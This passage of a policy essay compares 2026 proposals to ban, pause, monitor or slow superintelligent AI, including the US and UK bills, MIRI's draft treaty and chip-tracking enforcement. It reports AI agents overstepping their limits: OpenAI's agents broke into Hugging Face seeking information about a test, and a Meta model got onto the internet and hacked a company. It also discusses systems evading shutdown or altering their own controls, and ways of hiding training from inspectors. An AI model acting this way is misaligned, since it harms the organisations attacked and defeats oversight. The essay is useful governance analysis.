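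Some of these traits are much more dangerous than others. Evading shutdown is alarming in almost any capable system, but deception can be harmless, as when a program bluffs at poker or a chatbot plays a character in a detective game. A protein predictor that helps a company design a vaccine might also help someone design a toxin, so the weapons trait could cover the kind of narrow medical tool that supporters of a ban want to keep. A court could read the traits more narrowly, but a developer facing prison would not want to depend on that.

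Under the bill, company decision-makers and people acting outside any company could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. HK01 reports that employees who don't make decisions would instead face a ten-year ban from the industry, so a hobbyist could go to prison for something that would get an ordinary engineer at a large company banned. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, and would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means a company would have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The sponsors compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

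### Do today's models already qualify?

Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would criminalise today's AI for what future AI might do. He points out that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill and is not defined, although Casar has presented the bill as his answer to that problem. The ban depends on the wording of the first precursor, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that fitted that wording, even inside a company.

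Schlangen's best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors. In their September press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they say that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors. Schlangen accepts that people could argue about whether METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but he notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

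He is right about the bill's plain wording if automating part of the research is enough. OpenAI's agents already complete many research tasks on their own, which is automation in the ordinary sense. A defence lawyer could reply that "the process" of research means the whole of it, and that people still choose most of the goals. The bill would be much clearer if it specified which reading applies.

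Sanders and Casar might respond that the bill is meant to cover today's models, since the same press release says it would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". If they do want to stop abilities that models already have, Schlangen's objection is a disagreement about policy, and he would need to argue that those models are safe enough to keep. But "instead of humans" describes replacing researchers, whereas the bill's text also covers helping them work much faster. Common Dreams likewise describes the bill's target as AI building more advanced versions of itself "without human input", which is not how any company works today. The sponsors' explanations are therefore narrower than the text that a court would apply.

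Developers might be able to keep some existing models by removing the forbidden traits, since the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This could be difficult because finding a security flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in, and a coding agent that couldn't speed up AI research at all would probably be a poor programmer.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. An executive who approves a large training run knows that the model may be very good at AI research, so she might be reckless before anyone has tested it. Supporters could reply that this rightly pushes her to get evidence first. Recklessness is a reasonable standard when someone ignores a clear limit, but it is much harsher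 when the law only forbids traits that "could lead to" something. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid.

Legislators might write a better capability test by starting with promises that companies have already made. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The companies have therefore accepted in principle that some measured abilities should halt their work, but not that an outsider should decide when a model has reached them or that a mistake should be a crime.

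The bill was still in committee in both chambers in the autumn. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, asked her party to prioritize the pause and the ban on the first day of the new Congress. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. They would probably also need two-thirds of each chamber to overcome a veto, since President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

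### A definition based on public authority

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the British House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes its definition of a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition doesn't compare machines with people.

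This is an outcome test, but the word "can" would let officials act before the damage occurred, which answers part of the lawyer's objection. The definition also avoids arguments about whether a machine is as clever as a well-educated adult. The bill applies to any machine that can stop the police, the army or the courts from doing their jobs.

The definition can also cover narrow systems. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, an earlier draft, defines AI as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify. A hacking program that learned from each attack and could shut down the emergency services might legally count as a superintelligence, even if it couldn't hold a conversation. That makes sense as security policy, because the danger to the public is the same whether or not the system is general. But this wording doesn't separate AGI research from narrow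 AI research, which was the purpose of Yampolskiy's classification.

Officials would also have trouble proving their case. The agents that broke into Hugging Face circumvented two companies' security, but they did not stop any public authority from working. Courts might disagree about whether the incident was an early sign of the forbidden ability or an ordinary break-in. A company could be confident that a small protein predictor was lawful, but it would have little idea whether the large training run was lawful until the model existed.

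Sobel has also supported an emergency shutdown amendment that uses a different definition. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", a system would need to be capable of all three, so the hacking program would probably not qualify unless it could also escape its operators and cause an international crisis.

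In Sobel's British bill, according to Mondaq, a "precursor" is a resource or input that could be used to develop superintelligence, whereas in the American bill it is something a system can do. The British government would monitor such inputs and restrict them so that they didn't materially contribute to superintelligence. They could include the students' training algorithm, which all five tests tend to miss, but also chips, electricity and mathematics textbooks. The bill's effect would therefore depend mostly on which inputs ministers chose. Unless the bill limited their choice, it would amount to a general power over the computer industry.

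The bill has little chance of becoming law in this form. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short case for new legislation, and the government has said that the bill is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Parliament had scheduled the second reading, normally the first full debate, for Friday 13 November. If MPs haven't had time to debate a bill on such a Friday, a single objection can stop it from going further that day. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had predicted that the bill would go no further without government support. The date passed with little press coverage, and the bill has not become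 law.

### Bills about self-improvement

Two other American proposals focus on self-improvement and either leave superintelligence undefined or give it a minor role. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary of his planned Human Control Over AI Act in late September. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity.

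Khanna's ban is narrower than the first precursor in the Sanders–Casar bill. A coding agent that proposed an improvement for an engineer to review would probably be lawful, because it would not make the change on its own. The students' algorithm and the interpretability study would be lawful for the same reason. Changing a shutdown control is also much easier to recognise than "greatly accelerating" research, since a company can record who altered the control and when.

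The weakness of a definition based on human involvement is that a person can approve a change without understanding it. If agents suggest 1,000 improvements a day and an engineer spends eight hours reviewing them, she has less than 30 seconds for each. She would be in the loop but have almost no control over the direction of the research. Khanna would partly address this by licensing the training and deployment of frontier models and placing independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. The auditors could look at how review worked in practice.

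The proposed agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Naming developers is a simple way to exempt biologists and graduate students, but the list is already questionable because it omits Meta. MeriTalk reports that Meta has acknowledged that one of its models got onto the internet after an error in a test and hacked another company.

Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act the month after the Hugging Face incident. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, to track how well AI systems can do AI research. It would not ban anything. The centre could ask developers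 for internal figures, including their estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. Its pre-release evaluations would have to test each frontier model's ability to do AI research by itself.

A monitoring law can use a looser definition than a criminal law. If it wrongly includes an ordinary coding tool, the company only has to report some extra figures, whereas the same mistake in a criminal law could send someone to prison. Legislators could also use the figures to write a better ban later. For example, a law might require a licence once AI completed more than a stated share of a laboratory's research without review. Companies could still reduce that share by having someone click "approve", so the centre would need to check how carefully people were reviewing the work.

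A developer that has no testing agreement with the government might have nothing to report under the bill. The press release describes the bill as adding transparency to testing agreements between the government and industry, and Whitesides said it would apply "when frontier labs partner with federal evaluators". The bill would also give the government no new power to stop what it found.

| Proposal | What it would cover | What it would do | Status |
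|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | AI that exceeds humans in most domains or could disempower them, any of six precursors, and training above 10^25 operations | Ban the first two, pause the third | In committee in both chambers, with a new Congress due in January 2027 |
| Sobel | AI that can seriously damage British security by disabling public authorities | Ban it, and monitor and restrict inputs | Government opposed, second reading set for 13 November 2026, not law |
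| Khanna | AI that improves itself or changes its own controls | Ban it until an agency approves, and license frontier models | Announced in September 2026 from a summary |
| Whitesides and Harrigan | AI systems' ability to do AI research | Monitor and test it | Introduced in the House |

Casar has since become interested in something closer to Khanna's plan. Reason reports that he posted "Ban RSI" in early November and then told a podcast that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which might attract Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he pointed to his existing bill, which doesn't define recursive self-improvement. The narrower bill would need a definition. He could combine Khanna's ban on systems changing their own controls with the figures that Whitesides and Harrigan want to collect, but he would still have to decide how much human review makes AI research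 lawful.

### Has AGI already arrived?

On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the model probably also met the definition in that day's summary of the bill, which required a system only to match people across a broad range of tasks. In that case, the bill would make releasing the model a crime.

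People who think AGI has arrived usually point to the breadth of current models, while those who disagree point to work the models can't reliably finish, such as most freelance projects. Both sides can accept all of these facts, so better measurements won't end the dispute unless people first agree on what counts as AGI.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed a percentage score for AGI, which at least gives the argument a common scale. Legislators could write such a score into law so that developers would know the limit. But a model at 99% would be no safer than one at 100%, and developers could stay under the limit by leaving one ability weak. The overall score also doesn't measure danger. A model might lose points for poor audio processing or memory and still be excellent at hacking, while a model with no exceptional skills might score well and pose no threat.

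The dispute gives companies a reason to use the term "AGI" inconsistently. A developer may want investors to believe that it has built AGI and regulators to believe that it hasn't. A law that relied on companies' own descriptions would reward those that didn't say they had built it. The word "superintelligence" has similar problems. President Trump said in September that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which would extend the term to ordinary AI such as spam filters. A statute can define its own terms, but voters who hear about a "superintelligence ban" may picture very different machines from the ones it covers.

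The dispute over whether AGI already exists matters greatly for a law meant to stop future systems. If AGI doesn't exist yet, legislators can ban creating it and leave current products alone. If it does, a ban on creating it comes too late, and a ban on possessing it would require companies to destroy models that people already use. Legislators could also keep raising the standard for AGI so that the newest product always fell below it, but then the law would never apply to anything.

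Yampolskiy's moral classification has the same problem. In 2013 he could condemn AGI research without condemning any product on the market. If Brockman is right that AGI already exists, the same judgement now covers the people who maintain an ordinary office assistant. AGI would also have existed for some months without making humanity extinct, so reaching human-level ability would not by itself be the point of greatest danger. The argument against AGI research would have to rest on later developments, such as machines that far exceed people or that build their successors without supervision. The bills of 2026 have mostly moved in that direction already. Their titles and definitions refer to superintelligence and self-improvement and hardly mention AGI.

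A legislature could avoid both words by choosing a baseline. It might require a licence for any model that did substantially better on a fixed set of tests, in areas such as hacking, biology and AI research, than the best model on public sale on a given date. Nobody would have to decide whether the baseline model was an AGI, and existing products would stay legal. But developers would gradually find it easier to train against the tests, and a new model could exceed the baseline in a dangerous ability that the tests left out.

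## Could a restriction be enforced, and would it reduce the risk?

Officials can enforce a law only if they can find out who is breaking it, whatever definition the law uses. Training a large model is easier to detect than research on algorithms, because it takes thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a building to hold the chips. Devising a better training algorithm may take only three people and a few chips, and any of them could memorise the result and take it elsewhere.

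### What inspectors could find

The H100, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA, draws up to 700 watts. A data centre with 100,000 of them therefore needs about 70 megawatts before cooling, enough to power more than 50,000 American homes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers data centres of this size hard to hide. In its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI says intelligence services could probably also find data centres with 10,000 chips. It is unsure about those with 1,000 and expects those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

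The table lists those judgements alongside what each cluster could do. The times use MIRI's optimistic assumptions about how efficiently the chips run, and the prices extrapolate from its 2025 figure of about $500,000 for 16 chips.

| H100 chips | Price | Could officials find them? | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | With great difficulty | 2 years | 200 years |
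| 100 | $3 million | With difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |

Training a frontier model now takes 10^26 operations or more. A secret group with 1,000 chips would need three years to train one, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. But the same group could exceed a limit of 10^24 operations in 12 days. Officials could therefore stop secret runs at today's frontier much more reliably than they could enforce a low limit.

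Regulators could track new chips from the factory, because only a few companies are involved in making them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, so tracking may become harder.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training from ordinary use. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the network's weights, whereas separate copies of a finished model can answer questions while exchanging little data. Officials could limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs impractical. They could also measure power and heat, or rerun a sample of a company's declared work and check that the results match. Reinforcement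 learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use because the model spends much of its training time producing answers. Chips that could securely report how they are being used might eventually replace inspectors, but MIRI thinks they are two to five years away.

Research on algorithms offers much less to inspect. MIRI would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, since it thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could keep track of that many people. But as AI agents take over more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people and so has fewer possible whistleblowers.

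### Why a fixed limit weakens

A fixed limit on computing power can become ineffective within a few years as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, a developer needs an eighth as much after two years, so a model that takes 8 × 10^24 operations today would then take 10^24. MIRI uses almost the same rate, a threefold fall each year, which it takes from a study of past trends.

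The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall. If officials began by exempting clusters of up to 16 H100s, they would have to lower the limit to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years a single H100 would exceed the limit, and eventually officials would have to monitor home computers. MIRI doubts that anyone could do this and thinks it would be wrong to try.

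Progress also comes in jumps. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who adjusted the limit once a year could not react to such a jump in time.

A rule that merely kept computing power growing at its old rate would not have prevented Anthropic's recent acceleration, which did not come from faster growth in training compute. A cap on total computing power would have done more, because it would also have limited the chips available for testing new algorithms. Nobody knows how much that would slow the search for better algorithms, so a government that wanted a lasting limit would probably have to restrict some research as well.

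### The MIRI draft

MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10^23 operations. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the main limit. MIRI set that limit so low because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and to leave some margin for better algorithms.

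Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a facility that inspectors could visit. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. The owner of 50 chips in an office might have to send them to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

The draft's second category covers research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. A method for training one large model across hundreds of small, hidden clusters might do both. A technical body would keep a list of approved training methods, and monitored runs could use only those. The two students with the cheaper training algorithm could not try it in a medium-sized run until that body approved it. The draft covers the algorithms that most legal definitions miss, but it does so by restricting ideas.

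The technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe, even above the main limit. MIRI admits that its definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. This flaw would do little harm, because training a spellchecker doesn't require 10^22 operations.

A country that broke the agreement would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions first, and other members could eventually act to disrupt its project. The restrictions might last for decades. MIRI suggests lifting them once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over many years, and once governments can control misuse and the spread of dangerous models.

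MIRI believed that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it in late 2025. It also warned that they should act before AI could substantially automate its own development, because after that officials would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. AI can already do some of this work. A company that could not train a new model could still use its existing agents to develop better algorithms on chips the agreement allows. To prevent this, inspectors would need to know what the agents were working on, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

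### Work that moves abroad or into secret

Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy considered earlier versions of these ideas in their 2015 survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. They thought regulation would have to be global, since research could otherwise move to countries with looser rules. They found mass surveillance ethically troubling and unlikely to win political support for the sake of AGI alone, but noted that advanced research tends to need large investments, which less drastic monitoring might detect. They rejected giving up AGI altogether as unworkable, because no society had permanently abandoned a general technology with so many uses. This view of bans is much more pessimistic than the one Yampolskiy's 2013 argument implied.

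The point about investment has held up well. In 2015 a researcher could reasonably fear that someone would build AGI on an ordinary computer, whereas today's frontier models depend on equipment that costs billions of dollars. But a national ban would be easy to avoid. If Britain alone prohibited large training runs, a company could keep its researchers in London and train its models in Texas.

Secrecy matters more if secret developers are also more careless. Suppose open development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a secret project, with less testing, would carry a 30% risk if it succeeded. If a ban stopped all open development but a secret project was certain to succeed, the risk would triple. If the secret project had a one in three chance of succeeding, the ban would make no difference, and if it had a one in ten chance, the risk would fall to 3%. A ban that some people evade can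 therefore be worthwhile if it makes them unlikely to succeed.

Keeping track of chips would help a great deal against secret projects by forcing them to work slowly and on a small scale. This protection would weaken as algorithms improved, and MIRI concedes that governments might one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

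### Losing ground to China

President Trump's main argument against restriction is the race with China. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote in September, as quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. MIRI accepts part of this argument, estimating that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, MIRI estimates that the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years.

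MIRI therefore wants the United States and China to lead the agreement together and inspect each other. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk*, Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, instead proposes that a coalition of strong countries ban superintelligence at home and deter everyone else from building it, using the West's control over the chips that frontier training requires. His plan could begin without Chinese consent, but it would weaken as China learned to make its own chips. MIRI's plan would last longer if both governments joined, but there is little sign that they will.

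In September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China signed, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a slowdown that month, China's president, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused the Americans of trying to preserve their dominance. Each government suspects that the other would use safety as a pretext.

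The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei (2026) welcomes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline doesn't require either country to give anything up, so agreeing to one is little evidence that either would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. But if an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

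Whether a country would lose by stopping first also depends on what the winner gets, and Trump and Miotti disagree about this more than they do about China. If a country could control a superintelligence, arriving second might be disastrous. If nobody could, the first country to build one would endanger itself as much as its rival, so each would have reason to stop the other without wanting to build one itself.

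### Chips that pile up during a pause

Suppose a treaty banned large training runs for three years, while factories doubled the world's stock of AI chips every year and algorithms became three times as efficient every year. When the ban ended, developers would have eight times as many chips, and each could do the work of 27 chips before the ban, so they could immediately train models with the equivalent of 216 times the old computing power. Without the ban, they would have reached the same point through several generations of models, with a chance to find problems in each.

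Bostrom's warning that development could restart explosively is therefore reasonable if a ban covers only training. MIRI's draft is meant to prevent the build-up by restricting algorithm research and letting the governing council cap how many chips factories make each year. The cap would allow owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a strict cap would stop the stock from growing much. If research had also stopped, developers would have little more computing power at the end of the ban than at the start. Governments could also raise the training limit in steps.

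The existing chips would still be a danger if a country left the agreement. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days, by the table's assumptions. Other governments would have to agree on a response in that time, and attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. MIRI considered decommissioning the chips and the factories, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but it preferred to let people keep the benefits of current AI. Governments would probably only consider an agreement that keeps the chips, but such an agreement depends on a quick response if a country leaves.

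### The power of the enforcers

An agreement that can stop anyone from training a powerful model gives great power to whoever runs it. MIRI's draft would put a council in charge, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Their inspectors would work in data centres around the world, and the council might be able to switch off chips remotely if it could not verify how people were using them. India could join the agreement and have no vote on any of this. A government could also use a register of AI researchers to harass its critics.

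MIRI replies that the present course is more dangerous for democracy. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Mint reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has similarly warned of power passing from governments to a handful of companies and individuals.

MIRI's comparison partly undermines its own case. MIRI fears that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey, and if so, nobody would gain lasting power by building one. The comparison works better for less capable systems, which companies might well control and which could still help a small group watch or manipulate everyone else.

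Giving both members a veto makes it harder for either to abuse the agreement alone, but it also makes the rules harder to update. If someone published a much more efficient algorithm, the head of the technical body could lower the training limit at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it, so a government that wanted the agreement to fail could block the update by voting no.

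### The exemption for safety research

Yampolskiy's boards could exempt work on safety and control, and nearly every later proposal has a similar exception. These exceptions are hard to write because safety research often needs capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares alignment research on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not deceive or attack anyone coherently and so gave researchers little to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

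A company could exploit a broad exemption for safety research. It might say that it had to train a more capable model to learn how such models deceive people. That could be true, but the company would still end up with the more capable model. If officials refused all such requests, researchers might have to prepare for the problems of advanced systems by studying less capable systems that don't have those problems.

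But much safety work doesn't require a new frontier model. Researchers can examine the inside of an existing network, test how it behaves under pressure or try to build a monitor that catches it cheating. MIRI's draft would allow all of this, with up to 10^23 operations for further training. Anthropic's agents studied weak supervisors using existing models, which suggests that researchers have plenty to do before they need larger ones.

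MIRI doubts that AI will solve the alignment problem. Early AGIs might not be capable enough to align a superintelligence, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Trusting a system's advice on alignment would be unsafe without first knowing whether the system was aligned.

A workable exemption could therefore allow broad access to existing models but strictly limit the training of new ones. Before a developer could train a larger model, an outside body would have to decide that the research question was important, that no existing model could answer it, and that the developer could contain the new model. The exemption could also require the developer to agree in advance not to sell the model. Otherwise, developers would tend to seek exemptions for the models they expected to be most profitable.

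### Slowing down instead of stopping

Some in the AI industry asked for a way to slow development before companies had agreed to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake, Quartz (2026) reported. The next month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

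Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He was worried by AI's growing role in its own development and by the Hugging Face incident. He thought a more capable group of agents with similar aims might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check training as well as finished models. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries, to the extent that they could verify it. Training would continue throughout. A slower pace would free resources for alignment, testing, interpretability and running operations well,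 according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised evaluators the same access, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. Under the second step, competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Amodei wanted the government to grant waivers, while Altman said companies could start without them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not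 have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing those agents internally.

Competition makes voluntary promises hard to keep. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) also describes this problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to letting the companies set the terms at all. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limiting the pace of development. A limit agreed among the leading companies could protect their lead. That possibility is a good reason to want a public regulator, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

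So far there is more evidence that the companies have accepted scrutiny than that they have slowed down. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI interrupted training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned run was reportedly on hold in September. But METR's study of Anthropic, which continued for almost seven weeks after Amodei's essay, found progress at about twice the earlier pace. Those weeks are too few to judge a policy by, and work already under way could explain much of the progress in them, but they provide no evidence that the company had slowed down.

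In November Amodei proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can make it safe. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Miotti thinks slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Common Dreams reports that Senator Sanders made the same point, saying that the driver of a car heading for a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the gas. They are right if the extra time brings no progress on control. Suppose, though, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% and each year of safety research removes a tenth of what remains. Two more years would lower it to about 16%, and ten years to about 7%. Amodei expects much faster progress, since he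 thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is wrong, slowing down only postpones the danger, while a ban that held would keep postponing it until someone found a solution.

### The American policy of encouragement

The Trump administration rejects both a ban and a compulsory slowdown. In his UN speech on 22 September, Trump promised to encourage superintelligence and dismissed international oversight as a "globalist scheme". Less than an hour earlier, Guterres had called for "responsible pacing", citing a new UN scientific report that warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Trump responded to such warnings by saying that the same people had made false predictions about climate change. Even if that were true, it would not be evidence about AI, and some of the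 warnings come from the people who build it.

A week later Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't access systems without authorization. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside evaluator checks them again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

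The accord covers training, so it could catch a failure like OpenAI's before release. But it names no common auditor or standard test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so companies can choose their own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

AI companies' record of policing themselves gives reason for doubt. OpenAI had not switched on any checks of its agents' records when the agents attacked Hugging Face. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. METR could tell because Anthropic had let it see internal data. The finding supports outside evaluation, but it also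 shows how much such evaluation depends on a company's permission. Under a voluntary accord, a company that disliked a finding like this could choose a different evaluator next time.

The policy lets the benefits continue and avoids giving China a lead. It would be sensible if the danger were small or if companies reliably noticed trouble in time, but it provides no way to stop a company that notices trouble and carries on anyway.

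### Resilience

Governments could also accept that powerful AI will spread, and work to make society harder to damage. Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, prefer this approach. A hospital could keep paper procedures in case its computers fail, software companies could use AI to find and fix their own security flaws, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment against an engineered disease. These measures don't require anyone to define AGI or inspect a data centre, and they would also help against human attackers.

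Defensive measures take time, however. Axios reports that after the July incident, Altman said companies might have to pace AI development so that society had time to "harden" against new abilities. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software this month but the hospitals need a year to repair them, access to the same model for defence does not protect them in the meantime.

MIRI thinks resilience would fail even with more time, because some attacks may be much cheaper than any defence. In its example of biological weapons, a laboratory might design a pathogen in weeks, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. MIRI also expects superintelligence to make possible new kinds of weapon or manipulation that nobody has prepared for. That prediction cannot be tested now, but the difficulty is real, because a government can only stockpile supplies, such as masks for a virus, against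 threats it has imagined.

Hugging Face's success in shutting out OpenAI's agents is modest evidence for resilience. The agents were seeking information about a test, and Hugging Face still lost control of several private databases before shutting them out. Better defences would probably have limited the damage, but they would be less useful against a system that planned better than the defenders and was prepared to wait.

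## How much agreement is there among researchers and the public?

A profession can treat a kind of work as unethical only if most of its members agree. If one AI engineer in ten refuses to work on AGI, companies can hire the other nine. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had more success because the few people able to do that research mostly shared their view. A legal ban needs agreement from a much larger group, since voters have to elect the legislators who pass it and keep supporting it when that means giving something up. A classification would have little effect without wide agreement, though such agreement wouldn't show that AGI is dangerous.

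### Researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies, ran a survey for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds of the 475 respondents were in academia. According to The Decoder, 70% opposed the idea that researchers should halt work aimed at AGI until they had a way to fully control such systems, although 82% wanted any AGI built by private companies to be under public control.

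The result doesn't mean 70% think AGI is safe. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, which appears to describe the same survey, groups people who opposed a halt with people who thought one would be unenforceable. "Fully control" is also a strict condition. For anyone who agreed with Yampolskiy that full control is impossible, supporting a halt would have meant supporting a permanent end to the research. Many respondents may also have seen no hurry, since 76% thought scaling up existing systems was unlikely to produce AGI.

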